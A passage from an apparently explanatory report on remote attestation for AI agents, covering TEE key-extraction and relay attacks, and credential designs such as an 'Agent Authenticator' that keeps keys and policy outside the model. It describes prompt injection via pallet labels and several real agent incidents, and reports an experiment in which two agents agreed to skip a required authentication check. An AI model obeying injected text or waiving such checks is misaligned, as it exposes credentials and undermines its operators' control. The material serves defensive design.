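| C | The quote from case A in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | A forged outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected |

Case B matters most to Sokolov, because the action looks properly authorized in the record while the register values don't match the operator's claim about the model. He proposes reporting two verdicts for every action, one on authorization (authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate) and one on the platform (attested, contested or expired), which makes nine combinations. The experiment covered three, because every action in its artificial record was authorized.

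Sokolov acknowledges several limits. The TPM was emulated in software, so the experiment tests the protocol but gives no hardware guarantee. His verifier did not check a manufacturer's endorsements or produce results in a standard format, and the mapping from his verdicts to the draft standards for such results is provisional. The record did not come from a real agent, and the model's register held an invented digest rather than the hash of a model file. He also ran only one test for each verdict. "Expired", for example, is also meant to cover lapsed certificates, which he did not test. An operator would probably want a separate verdict for those, because a lapsed certificate calls for renewal, while a replayed quote suggests an attack.

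All four results were expected, because they follow from the properties of hashes and signatures. The experiment is still useful because it shows that existing tools can bind an action to a quote. Sokolov says that the binding method is not new and that his contribution is applying it to an agent's record.

The binding prevents anyone from changing the outcome after the TPM has signed, but a program that is allowed to use the attestation key can submit the hash of an invented outcome. The TPM would sign it together with a full set of approved register values. The four cases don't test this weakness. To rule it out, the approved software has to stop other programs from using the key this way, and the verifier needs some reason to believe that it does. Without both, a valid quote shows that this machine signed this outcome while its registers held these values, but not that the model produced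 it.

Sokolov's records are for investigating an action later. The warehouse server has to decide before the robot moves, so the robot would bind a hash of its request to the TPM quote instead of an outcome. The server could then check that the TPM had signed the quote for a request naming this aisle and pallet, and an attacker could not attach the quote to a different request.

### Loaded, correct and well behaved

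Passing attestation gives direct evidence that a robot loaded certain code, if the root of trust and the signing key are sound. It does not give direct evidence that the code is correct or that the model will behave well.

Asad and colleagues write that "The measurement is an identity, not a behavioural assertion." It can show which program a machine has loaded, but not whether that program is correct. If a supplier ships a program with a back door, the program's hash will still match the supplier's reference value. Similarly, if the approved planning program mistakenly treats a missing scanner reading as an empty aisle, every robot in the building could pass attestation while running the faulty program.

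Attestation can still help make the case that a program is correct. Suppose an independent laboratory has tested one version of the planning program for a thousand hours and published its hash. Without attestation, the operator doesn't know whether this robot has the version that was tested. A matching hash shows that it does. The strength of the case then depends on the tests, and the operator also has to know how the hash relates to the code that people reviewed. Asad and colleagues note that a verifier can predict a launch digest only if every component's build is reproducible byte for byte, and that a single timestamp inside a program is enough to prevent a match.

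Good behaviour is harder to establish because it depends on the model's inputs as well as its code. A model may propose a dangerous route even if the code that runs it has no errors. Its weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can review them line by line like a program. Testers can try the model in many situations, and attestation can show that the robot has the weights they tested, but the robot will still meet situations they did not try.

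### Measuring the weights, the prompt and the tools

An operator who wants attestation to cover the agent must add the agent's parts to the measurements. Sokolov points out that this takes deliberate engineering and that not all deployments do it today. He also notes that Linux already has a system for measuring files, the Integrity Measurement Architecture. Hashing a model takes a tolerable amount of time and can be done once, at start-up. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second needs 14 seconds.

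A hash of the weights would reveal that someone had swapped the model for a cheaper one or retrained it. The loading program should hash the same bytes it puts into memory, because otherwise an attacker could replace the file after it is measured and before it is loaded. If the robot calls a model over the internet, it has no weights to hash, so it can measure only the address and the model name in its own settings. The company that runs the model would have to supply evidence from its own servers.

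The standing instructions in the prompt are just as important and much easier to change. Deleting the line "stop if a person enters the aisle" doesn't alter the weights, but it does change the prompt's hash. Many prompts also include the date, the robot's position or the current task, so their hash would differ with every request. The operator can avoid this by measuring the fixed instructions separately. Every approved change to the instructions then needs a new reference value.

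The operator can measure the list of tools, their descriptions and any tool code on the robot. This would catch a new tool that lets the agent open fire doors. It could miss a change to a tool on another company's server, because the company can change what the tool does without changing its description. That server would need to attest separately. With the weights, prompt and tools all measured, attestation would identify what Otsuka and colleagues call the configured agent, and not only the computer it runs on.

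Even complete measurements wouldn't let an investigator reproduce what the agent did, because many models choose their words partly at random. Sokolov explains that repeating the run exactly would also require the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and the same numerical software. Computers round the result of each addition, so a GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order may get a slightly different total. Zero-knowledge proofs of model execution, which he mentions as a complementary method, provide evidence about the calculation instead of the machine. They could show that certain weights produced a certain output, but not that the output was a sensible action for a robot.

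Some of the inputs that determine the agent's behaviour don't exist when the operator draws up the reference values. The operator can hash the approved prompt in advance, but nobody can compute a reference value for a pallet label that the robot has not yet seen. If the label contains an injected instruction, every measurement still matches its reference value, and the TPM signs the resulting request like any other.

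## When attestation keys are extracted or evidence is relayed

A verifier can perform every check correctly and still accept a machine that runs the wrong software. Anyone who copies a machine's attestation key can sign any measurements. An attacker without the key can forward the verifier's nonce to an uncompromised machine and return that machine's genuine answer. Researchers demonstrated both attacks in 2025 and 2026 on server processors of a kind that might run the warehouse agent's model.

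### How encrypted memory can leak a key

A server's processor and memory are separate chips that exchange data over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can record or alter this traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that an attacker can learn a lot from the addresses on the bus alone, which the processor does not encrypt. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes attack equipment built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. It cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

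TEEs encrypt the data itself, so an interposer sees only ciphertext. On current server processors, however, the encryption is deterministic. With a key k, the processor turns data m at address a into

C = E(k, a, m),

so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps writing either 0 or 1 to one address. An observer sees two meaningless blocks, X and Y, in the order X, Y, Y, X. He can't decrypt them, but the bits must be 0110 or 1001, and knowing any one of them settles which. If the bits come from a signing key, he has the key without having broken the cipher.

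The remedy is to mix in a value that changes with every write. Intel did this in the PC version of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this stronger design on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. At eight bytes for each 64-byte block, the changing values for a terabyte of data would take up 125 gigabytes, and the processor would also have to stop anyone from restoring old values. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

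### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited this weakness. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared at the end of September. TEE.fail, from the WireTap group, followed on 28 October. All three require someone to open the server and fit an interposer. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, whereas Battering RAM redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls.

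| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected products | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 |
| What the researchers obtained | SGX attestation key | Access to read and change SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

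The attacker needs less than an hour with the server itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail and adds that the attacker must also control the operating system kernel, but a machine's owner already does.

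An attacker with the attestation key extracted by WireTap can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code outside SGX's protection, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that encrypts its users' data, and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

TEE.fail goes further because SGX and TDX both rely on one Intel-signed enclave on each machine, whose key certifies that machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every security update. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. If the warehouse agent's model ran on such a server, the robot would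 receive a valid report while the server's owner read the model's inputs and rewrote its instructions.

Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from encryption software inside a virtual machine on AMD's processors, but did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX keep attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

Battering RAM also shows the weakness of checks made only at start-up. In 2024, members of the same team published BadRAM, which made two addresses lead to the same memory using equipment costing about $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The Battering RAM interposer behaves like ordinary memory while the server starts and begins redirecting addresses later, its designers told The Hacker News (2025).

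Neither Intel nor AMD treats these results as faults in its product. Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It assigned no number in the public register of vulnerabilities, but recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeons as additional protection against redirected addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption. Requiring the latest updates therefore does not protect a verifier against the TEE.fail attack, since a fully updated machine can still be vulnerable.

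### AMD's versioned keys and the stolen root seed

AMD protects its attestation key against an interposer better than Intel does, and it added a defence against attacks that use old firmware. In the first versions of SEV, each chip had one fixed attestation key. An attacker could install outdated firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports that claimed the newest version. For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which differs for each firmware version.

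The chip derives these keys from a root seed by repeated hashing. If V is the highest possible version, the root seed is S_V, and each lower version gets

S₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = H(Sᵢ).

Firmware with version i receives only Sᵢ and derives its signing key from it. AMD's version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the chip repeats the process for three layers of updatable code.

In a toy example with four versions, let H(x) be the remainder when x² is divided by 3,233, and let the root seed be 123.

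| Firmware version | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 123 | 2,197 | 3,173 | 367 |

An attacker who breaks into version 1 finds 3,173. Its square leaves the remainder 367, so he can also sign as version 0. To sign as version 2, he would need a number whose square leaves the remainder 3,173. He could try every number in this small example, but AMD's secrets are 256 bits long and its function is a cryptographic hash, which makes the search infeasible. The chip may still load the old firmware, but a relying party that requires version 2 will reject everything he can sign.

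This works only while nobody learns the root seed. An attacker who knows the seed, 123 in this example, can compute every secret in the table. On a real chip, he can sign as the current firmware and as versions that AMD has not yet released, so the relying party cannot keep him out by requiring a minimum version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a server's remote management controller can provide. They did not have to open the case or buy special equipment. An earlier group had obtained such seeds by disturbing the chip's supply voltage, which required physical access.

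The attack combines two design errors. On Milan, the firmware's signature covers its encrypted form instead of the code that runs. Shen and Qin interfered with the decryption to make the chip run their own code in place of an old, validly signed version. The versioned keys should have limited the damage. But the chip stores the root seed in fuses that software cannot read but can write to, and write access was enough to recover the seed.

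AMD (2021) had already listed the firmware flaw, with a severity of 6.9 out of 10. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls the first part of the attack a legacy problem and says that firmware released since the 2021 fix prevents it. Shen and Qin also print AMD's answer about the fuses, dated 29 April 2026, in which AMD's expert saw no need for action because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw.

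SEV-SNP is meant to protect a customer from whoever controls the host, but that person chooses the firmware and can reinstall the vulnerable version after an update. Shen and Qin found that Milan chips will still start that version and that AMD cannot change the permanent code responsible. An update can help an honest owner keep outsiders off the machine, but it doesn't protect the customer if the owner is dishonest.

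Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan. Later generations also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step. For future chips, they recommend write protection for the fuses. They also suggest deriving keys from the firmware's contents, as DICE does, though AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one version number. Neither change protects processors already in use, so a cautious relying party might reject Milan.

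Researchers have also extracted keys from smaller devices. In 2023 Hans Niklas Jacob and colleagues published faulTPM, an attack that uses voltage disturbances to expose the secrets of the firmware TPM in some AMD consumer processors. It required two to three hours of physical access to the machine. In 2024 Thomas Roche published EUCLEAK, which recovered a private key from a YubiKey 5 security key by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. This required opening the device and using about 11,000 euros' worth of equipment. Yubico's newer firmware avoids the flaw, but owners cannot update keys they already have. If the operator's backup token is one of the older models, its security therefore depends on the safe where it is kept.

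### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

In 2008, Bryan Parno described a way to get around attestation without extracting any keys. In his "cuckoo" attack, malware on one computer forwards the verifier's challenge to a TPM in another computer, which the attacker owns and keeps in a state the verifier will accept.

Suppose robot A in the warehouse has an altered planning program, and robot B, at its charging station, has the approved one. The operator's server sends A a nonce. A forwards it to B, B's TPM signs a quote, and A returns the quote as its own. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match the approved values, but none of this shows that the quote came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

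The operator can prevent this swap by requiring A's requests to carry evidence signed with A's enrolled key. A's TPM has recorded the altered program, so that evidence would reveal it. The permission should also name the robot, so that a permission issued to B cannot release A's motors. These checks do not stop a laptop from relaying requests through robot A itself. Timing the reply can limit how far away the signer could be, but ordinary attestation doesn't include timing.

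The problem is harder on a rented server, because the robot may not know in advance which machine will run its model. Attested TLS is meant to help by tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. Sakurai discusses two attacks on attested TLS that Muhammad Usama Sardar and colleagues published in 2026.

In a diversion attack, two machines run identical software and the attacker steers the connection to the one the relying party didn't intend. The attestation report correctly describes the machine that receives the connection. When the software is an agent, this can cause harm even if the attacker can't physically tamper with that machine, although Sakurai regards that case as harmless because both machines run approved code. Identical programs may be serving different robots, and if robot A reaches the process planning for robot B, it could receive a route for the wrong aisle. The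 operator needs to check which task the process is serving as well as which code it runs.

In a relay attack, the attacker opens one attested connection to an uncompromised machine and another to the relying party. He reuses the evidence from the first connection in the second and can read both. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697. According to Sakurai, designs whose evidence covers only a nonce are weak. If the evidence instead covers the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE. Sakurai argues that only a physical attack could then supply that key, but his argument excludes ordinary software bugs. Agent software reads untrusted text and calls many tools, so a bug that leaks the key is a realistic possibility. Sakurai also mentions a design that attests after the connection is established, which should prevent the relay.

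### When the exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable

Intel and AMD said in advance that their encryption does not protect against hardware tampering. It does protect against a thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) accept this division in *Proof of Cloud* but point out that an attestation report contains nothing about the processor's location, so a relying party cannot tell from it whether the machine is in a guarded building or an attacker's garage.

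The exclusion is reasonable for a model in a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. Installing an interposer there would involve several people, any of whom might report it. KU Leuven still names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and says the attack leaves no trace. Governments may not need an interposer, since they can order a provider to hand over data that passes through systems it controls. The Milan attack doesn't require entering the building, so guards can't stop someone who has taken over the host's remote management.

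When a robot works in its operator's own warehouse, the operator is the relying party and has no reason to deceive itself. The main threat is mechanics, contractors and visitors, who may find the robot unattended at night. The memory-bus attacks target server processors, so they don't directly apply to a small computer with a TPM, but faulTPM shows that a few hours of physical access to some machines is enough to extract the TPM's keys.

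Excluding attackers with physical access to the machine fails when the party holding it has a reason to lie, because the relying party then most needs protection from that holder. Suppose a delivery company's robot asks to enter someone else's warehouse. The company could save time by removing the robot's speed limit, and it can keep the robot on a workbench for as long as it likes. A laptop owner who wants his agent to pass a bank's software check also has a reason to lie and unlimited access to the machine.

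The number of accepted machines matters too. If one stolen key is enough to forge evidence, and each of N accepted machines has an independent probability p of losing its key, then the probability that an attacker has at least one usable key is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a thousand, a relying party that accepts 1,000 machines has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one compromised machine. If it accepts only five, the chance is about 0.5%. If it accepts every genuine Intel machine, an attacker who can buy a suitable server makes it nearly certain that at least one accepted machine is compromised.

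### Proof of Cloud, TEE Anchor and what they ask one to trust

Most responses to these attacks therefore restrict which machines' attestations are accepted. Chuang and colleagues report that services are adopting server location checks and lists of approved processors. The Ritual employee surveyed blockchain networks and found that every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them.

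| Reply | What the relying party checks | What it must trust besides the chip's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud | The TEE's report matches evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified | The provider's physical security and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The processor's identifier is in a shared registry | The people who inspected the machine and the members who voted to list it |
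| Sakurai's TEE Anchor | An organisation has signed a certificate for the processor's identifier | That organisation's physical security and record-keeping |

A confidential virtual machine and its virtual TPM record some of the same start-up events, so Rezabek and colleagues have the verifier compare the two records. Further evidence ties the virtual TPM to the host and to the provider's certificate. Evidence assembled from two different machines should then fail to match. Their prototype ran on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud, and they prove in a formal model that the scheme withstands malicious host software. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no registers for events after launch.

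The design assumes that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by physically attacking the hardware its customers use. That is plausible for a large company with many customers, but less so for a small host with one valuable customer, or for a provider acting under a secret court order. If the TPM evidence fails, the relying party is left with ordinary attestation.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance shares the name and aim but relies on human inspection. Its members verify that a particular provider holds a particular processor and record the result. According to the Ritual employee's post, only these inspections were operating, and the TPM checks and continuous monitoring were still planned. Inspecting processors one by one is slow, and an inspection provides little evidence of what happens to the machine afterward.

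TEE Anchor uses an identifier that every major TEE has and that is unique to its processor. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its own processors. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. This requires neither a TPM nor a shared registry. A report relayed from an attacker's server fails the check because it contains a different processor's identifier. A stolen attestation key doesn't help the attacker either, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the machine it came from. If the organisation sells a server, it can revoke the certificate it signed for that server without waiting for Intel or AMD.

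In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. He compares this with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM quote, but his figure leaves out the time to produce and send the TEE's own report. Rezabek and colleagues' design also gives evidence about the host's software, which TEE Anchor does not. Sakurai, who works at the confidential computing company Acompany, excludes attackers inside the organisation and hardware tampered with before delivery from his threat model. If a thief extracts a server's key during shipping and the organisation later certifies that server, the thief's forgeries will pass. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity on arrival where the platform allows it.

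Intel and AMD have their own versions. By September 2026 Intel was shipping a tool that lets owners sign for their SGX and TDX machines. AMD gives registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, but Shen and Qin note that delivery of this key depends on the chip's versioned key, so a leaked Milan root seed may expose the signing key too.

The warehouse operator already keeps a list of its robots' enrolled keys, which does for the robots what TEE Anchor does for servers. For the rented server, it could ask the provider to certify the machines that run the model. It could also use two providers and let a robot move only when both models judge the route clear. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that an attacker controls both answers is 0.01%. However, either provider could leak the secrets in the prompt, so the chance of a leak rises from 1%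 to 1.99%. The two providers should use processors from different manufacturers, because a flaw like Milan's would otherwise affect both.

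## Whether a trusted device means a trusted agent

The warehouse operator may know which robot signed a request and what software it loaded, but not which program on the robot requested the signature. A valid device signature does not establish either part of premise 3, which is that the request comes from the agent running in the approved software and that the agent's principal allows it.

### Device, process, agent and principal

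An agent's request involves four identities: the device that holds the key, the process (one running copy of a program on that device), the agent (the model together with its prompt, tools and memory) and the principal. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

| What happens | Device | Process | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents run on one laptop | Same | Different | Different | Usually the same |
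| An agent moves from a laptop to the cloud | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| A company updates the model overnight | Same | Same or restarted | Different | Same |
| An agent reads a malicious instruction | Same | Same | Same, with new text in its memory | Same |

Suppose one agent on a laptop answers email and another deploys software. If both sign with the laptop's key, a service can't tell them apart or withdraw access from only one. Separate keys help only if something stops the email agent from using the deployment key. On servers, a program called SPIRE can do this. According to Otsuka and colleagues, SPIRE checks the process that requests a credential, including the user account it runs under and the hash of the software package it came from. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't get the agent's credential just by requesting it.

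When an agent moves to the cloud, its hardware-bound key has to stay on the old device. The new machine needs its own key, and someone has to decide whether the principal's permission carries over. The agent's memory usually moves with it, so any injected instruction in that memory reaches the new machine even if the machine passes every attestation check.

An overnight update can change how the agent behaves without changing its key. If the model runs on another company's server, nothing on the laptop changes. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates that identity. The principal would have to approve the agent again after every update, including urgent fixes. Repeating the approval may be worthwhile for a robot if the operator's permission was based on tests of the old model.

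If the agent reads a malicious instruction, checking identities doesn't help, because the request still comes from the right agent on the right device.

### The Agent Authenticator

Passkeys already give people a good defence against credential theft. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or security key creates for one website. The browser supplies the site's name when the passkey signs, so a fake bank site can't obtain a signature that works at the real bank. But a person must approve each use, so an agent can't use a passkey unattended.

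*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) adapts the idea to agents. It presents a design and an informal security analysis. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements of performance, usability or deployment.

The design treats the agent and every program it starts as untrusted. A separate program called the runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. A third program, the authenticator, controls the agent's keys and runs where the agent can't interfere with it.

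The model can't reach any of the keys. The human approver has an ordinary passkey. The authenticator keeps the other keys in secure hardware. One identifies the authenticator, one signs its log of actions, and the rest, called credential keys, sign agents' requests. Each agent has a separate credential key for each service, so its key for a code host doesn't work on the payroll system. On a laptop, a credential key lasts until the human's permission expires or someone revokes it, while in the cloud it lasts for one task.

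A request then goes through five steps.

1. The runtime connects to the service, which returns a random challenge.
2. The runtime takes the service's name from the encrypted connection and gives it to the authenticator, along with the challenge and the action the agent wants.
3. The authenticator checks that the human's mandate permits the action, and asks the human for approval if the mandate requires it.
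4. The authenticator signs the service's name, the challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate, and a counter that rises with every signature.
5. The service checks all of these and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The runtime supplies the service's name because an attacker can mislead the model. Suppose the robot's agent reads a pallet label with a false notice that the fleet server has moved to an address an attacker controls. If the model supplied the name, it could request a signature for the real server and send that signature to the attacker, who could use it immediately. The runtime instead reads the name from the connection, and the authenticator has no key for the attacker's address.

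*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment that also supports keeping such checks outside the model. Two agents had instructions to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers who ran the experiment thought the models had treated the policy as negotiable. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but agents can't persuade an ordinary program to skip a check it enforces.

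The authenticator also has to distinguish the agent from other software on the machine. On a laptop, it signs only for processes that it launched. It identifies them by their ancestry and, where possible, by their publisher's signature. Ganesan concedes that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this software check, and that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature.

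Checking ancestry alone would also fail to exclude a malicious install script that the agent runs, because the script descends from a process that the authenticator launched. The script could request anything that the mandate allows without human approval. Coding agents often install other people's software, and Ganesan's own example of malicious local code is an install script.

### Assurance levels, mandates and delegation

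To spare services from interpreting each manufacturer's attestation format, Ganesan's authenticator converts the evidence into one of four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the keys are | What protects the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a TEE | The TEE isolates the code, and the evidence includes a measurement of the runtime |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | No hardware isolation |
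| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or the agent has only a cloud provider's identity for it | No hardware isolation |
| AL0 | In software | No hardware isolation |

A service can then apply one rule to every make of hardware, such as requiring AL2 and human approval before an agent publishes software. But a higher level isn't safer against every attacker, since AL3 includes the Intel and AMD designs that researchers defeated in 2025 and 2026. The operator's own robot at AL2 may deserve more trust than a stranger's server at AL3, because the stranger can open the server's case.

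A mandate is a statement, signed by a human, that limits what an agent may do. Ganesan's version lists the agent's key, the minimum assurance level, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. For the robot, a mandate might permit pallet moves in aisles 1 to 9 until six o'clock and require approval for anything involving a door.

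The human signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website, but here the challenge is the hash of the mandate, so existing phones and security keys work without modification. The mandate identifies the agent by its key rather than its model, so it can remain valid after a model update. Ganesan mentions a separate draft protocol that ties an agent's identity to TPM evidence about its model and policy.

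When an action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the human's device. The human's passkey then signs a hash of that exact request, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action. This is called step-up approval, and it works the same way whether the agent runs on the human's laptop or in a data centre.

An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent if its mandate permits this. Let S be the permitted services, A the permitted actions, t the expiry time and L the minimum assurance level. The second agent's mandate, marked with primes, must satisfy

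S′ ⊆ S, A′ ⊆ A, t′ ≤ t, L′ ≥ L.

Authority can therefore shrink at each step but never grow. An agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud gets a new key and a mandate of this kind. A service also has to work out whether one permission includes another. It may be unclear, for example, whether permission to "operate in aisle 7" includes permission to move someone else's pallet out of the way. Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons, and that no production-ready standard lets every service trace a chain of delegation back to the human.

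Narrowing permissions also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of them. One agent may have permission to read a customer list and another to send email. The original mandate included both permissions, but the person who signed it may not have considered that together they let the agents leak the list. Kurtz and Krawiecka raise the same problem for tools, since an agent could leak data by combining tools that are each legitimate.

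### Five incidents and the leaked credentials

Ganesan applies the design to five incidents, using accounts from the security companies Invariant Labs (2025), GitGuardian (2025) and Elastic Security Labs (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), and the news site VentureBeat (2026). Several involve GitHub, a site where developers store code, or npm, a public registry of software packages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), in the first row, is a common way to connect agents to tools.

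| Incident | Account | What happened | Ganesan's expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection, 2025 | Invariant Labs | A malicious issue report led an agent to copy private code into a public proposal | Contained: the mandate covers only named code repositories |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance | The title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secrets | Blocked: the agent's environment contains no secrets |
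| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | VentureBeat | Crafted branch names leaked tokens, and settings files bypassed safety prompts | Contained: the authenticator enforces the policy outside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | GitGuardian | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked: the disk holds no credentials |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | Elastic Security Labs | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' packages | Blocked: each publication needs human approval, and other machines can't use the keys |

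Ganesan calls these outcomes qualitative judgments, not measurements. They are most convincing for simple theft, because malware can't copy a key that can't leave the chip. But the Nx verdict depends on the developer having no older credentials on the disk for services that haven't adopted the design. The GitHub attack would still succeed if the mandate allowed the agent to read the private repository and write to the public one, and a developer could easily have a reason to allow both. Ganesan also chose the incidents to illustrate different failures, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attacks the design would stop.

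The paper also cites counts of credentials in agent tooling. Astrix Security (2025) examined 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found that 88% require credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. GitGuardian's 2026 survey of public code on GitHub found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds in 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. It also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, a more relevant figure for agents, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. Both companies sell products for managing or detecting secrets, so they benefit from alarming figures.

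Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, compromised company login systems, and people who knowingly approve something harmful. It also excludes much of what an agent does locally, such as editing files, because the authenticator observes only actions that need a credential. On the robot, the motor controller would have to require a signed request before each movement, or the agent could drive without involving the authenticator.

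### Designs on offer

*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026), published by the password-manager company 1Password, describes a similar design for agents on personal computers. An app that the user already trusts holds the device's key. When an agent asks for a credential, the app checks the publisher's signature on the agent's program and then issues a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. The agent exchanges this credential, together with evidence that the user has signed in, for a token that identifies both the agent and the user. Logs then show which agent acted for which user.

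This signature check distinguishes between programs from different publishers, but Culea acknowledges that it is weaker than hardware evidence. Two agents written as scripts may look identical, because the operating system checks only the signature of the program that runs them. A malicious program running under the same user account can still read a token from memory during the short time the token is valid.

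Culea adds a token for each tool call, which lasts about a minute and contains a hash of the declared intent. In the example, a coding agent has permission to propose a code change but reads an injected instruction to delete a branch and push to production. The service refuses because the agent's token doesn't cover those actions. However, in Culea's sequence diagram the agent itself records the intent and requests the token. A compromised agent could declare the attacker's goal as its intent and ask for another token. Protection therefore depends mostly on the limits that the human and the company set beforehand, and the hash adds little if those limits are broad.

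1Password for Claude already uses part of this design. It checks the program's signature, asks the person to approve each request, keeps sensitive values away from the agent and logs each grant. It doesn't yet include the tokens that identify both parties or the tokens for single calls.

The security company Smallstep ties an agent's credentials to the computer that runs it. In *Moving AI Agents Beyond OAuth Tokens with Hardware-Bound Identity*, a notice for a demonstration on 29 September 2026, the company promises to show what is "actually executing" a request. But device binding identifies only the computer, so if two agents run on one laptop, something else has to determine which of them made the request.

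Other companies rely on human approval. IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) reports that Yubico, which makes security keys, announced an approval system with IBM and the login company Auth0 in March 2026. Routine tasks continue without interruption, but for a risky one the system sends the details to a responsible person, who can approve it by touching a security key. Kaul, an identity specialist at IBM, gives the example of a $500,000 transfer to a named supplier in a post on Yubico's site.

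A second Yubico system, built with the access-management company Delinea, addresses cases where an organisation knows which agent acted but cannot prove that a verified person approved the action (SecurityBrief US, *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval*, 2026). Yubico planned early access from the second quarter of 2026.

A touch shows that someone was present at the key, but linking the approval to a particular person takes a PIN or fingerprint. The company Token uses a biometric device for this reason. In Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI*, Token's chief executive calls AI supervision of AI probabilistic and biometric identity deterministic. But biometric matching has error rates too, and even a perfect match doesn't show whether the person understood the request they approved.

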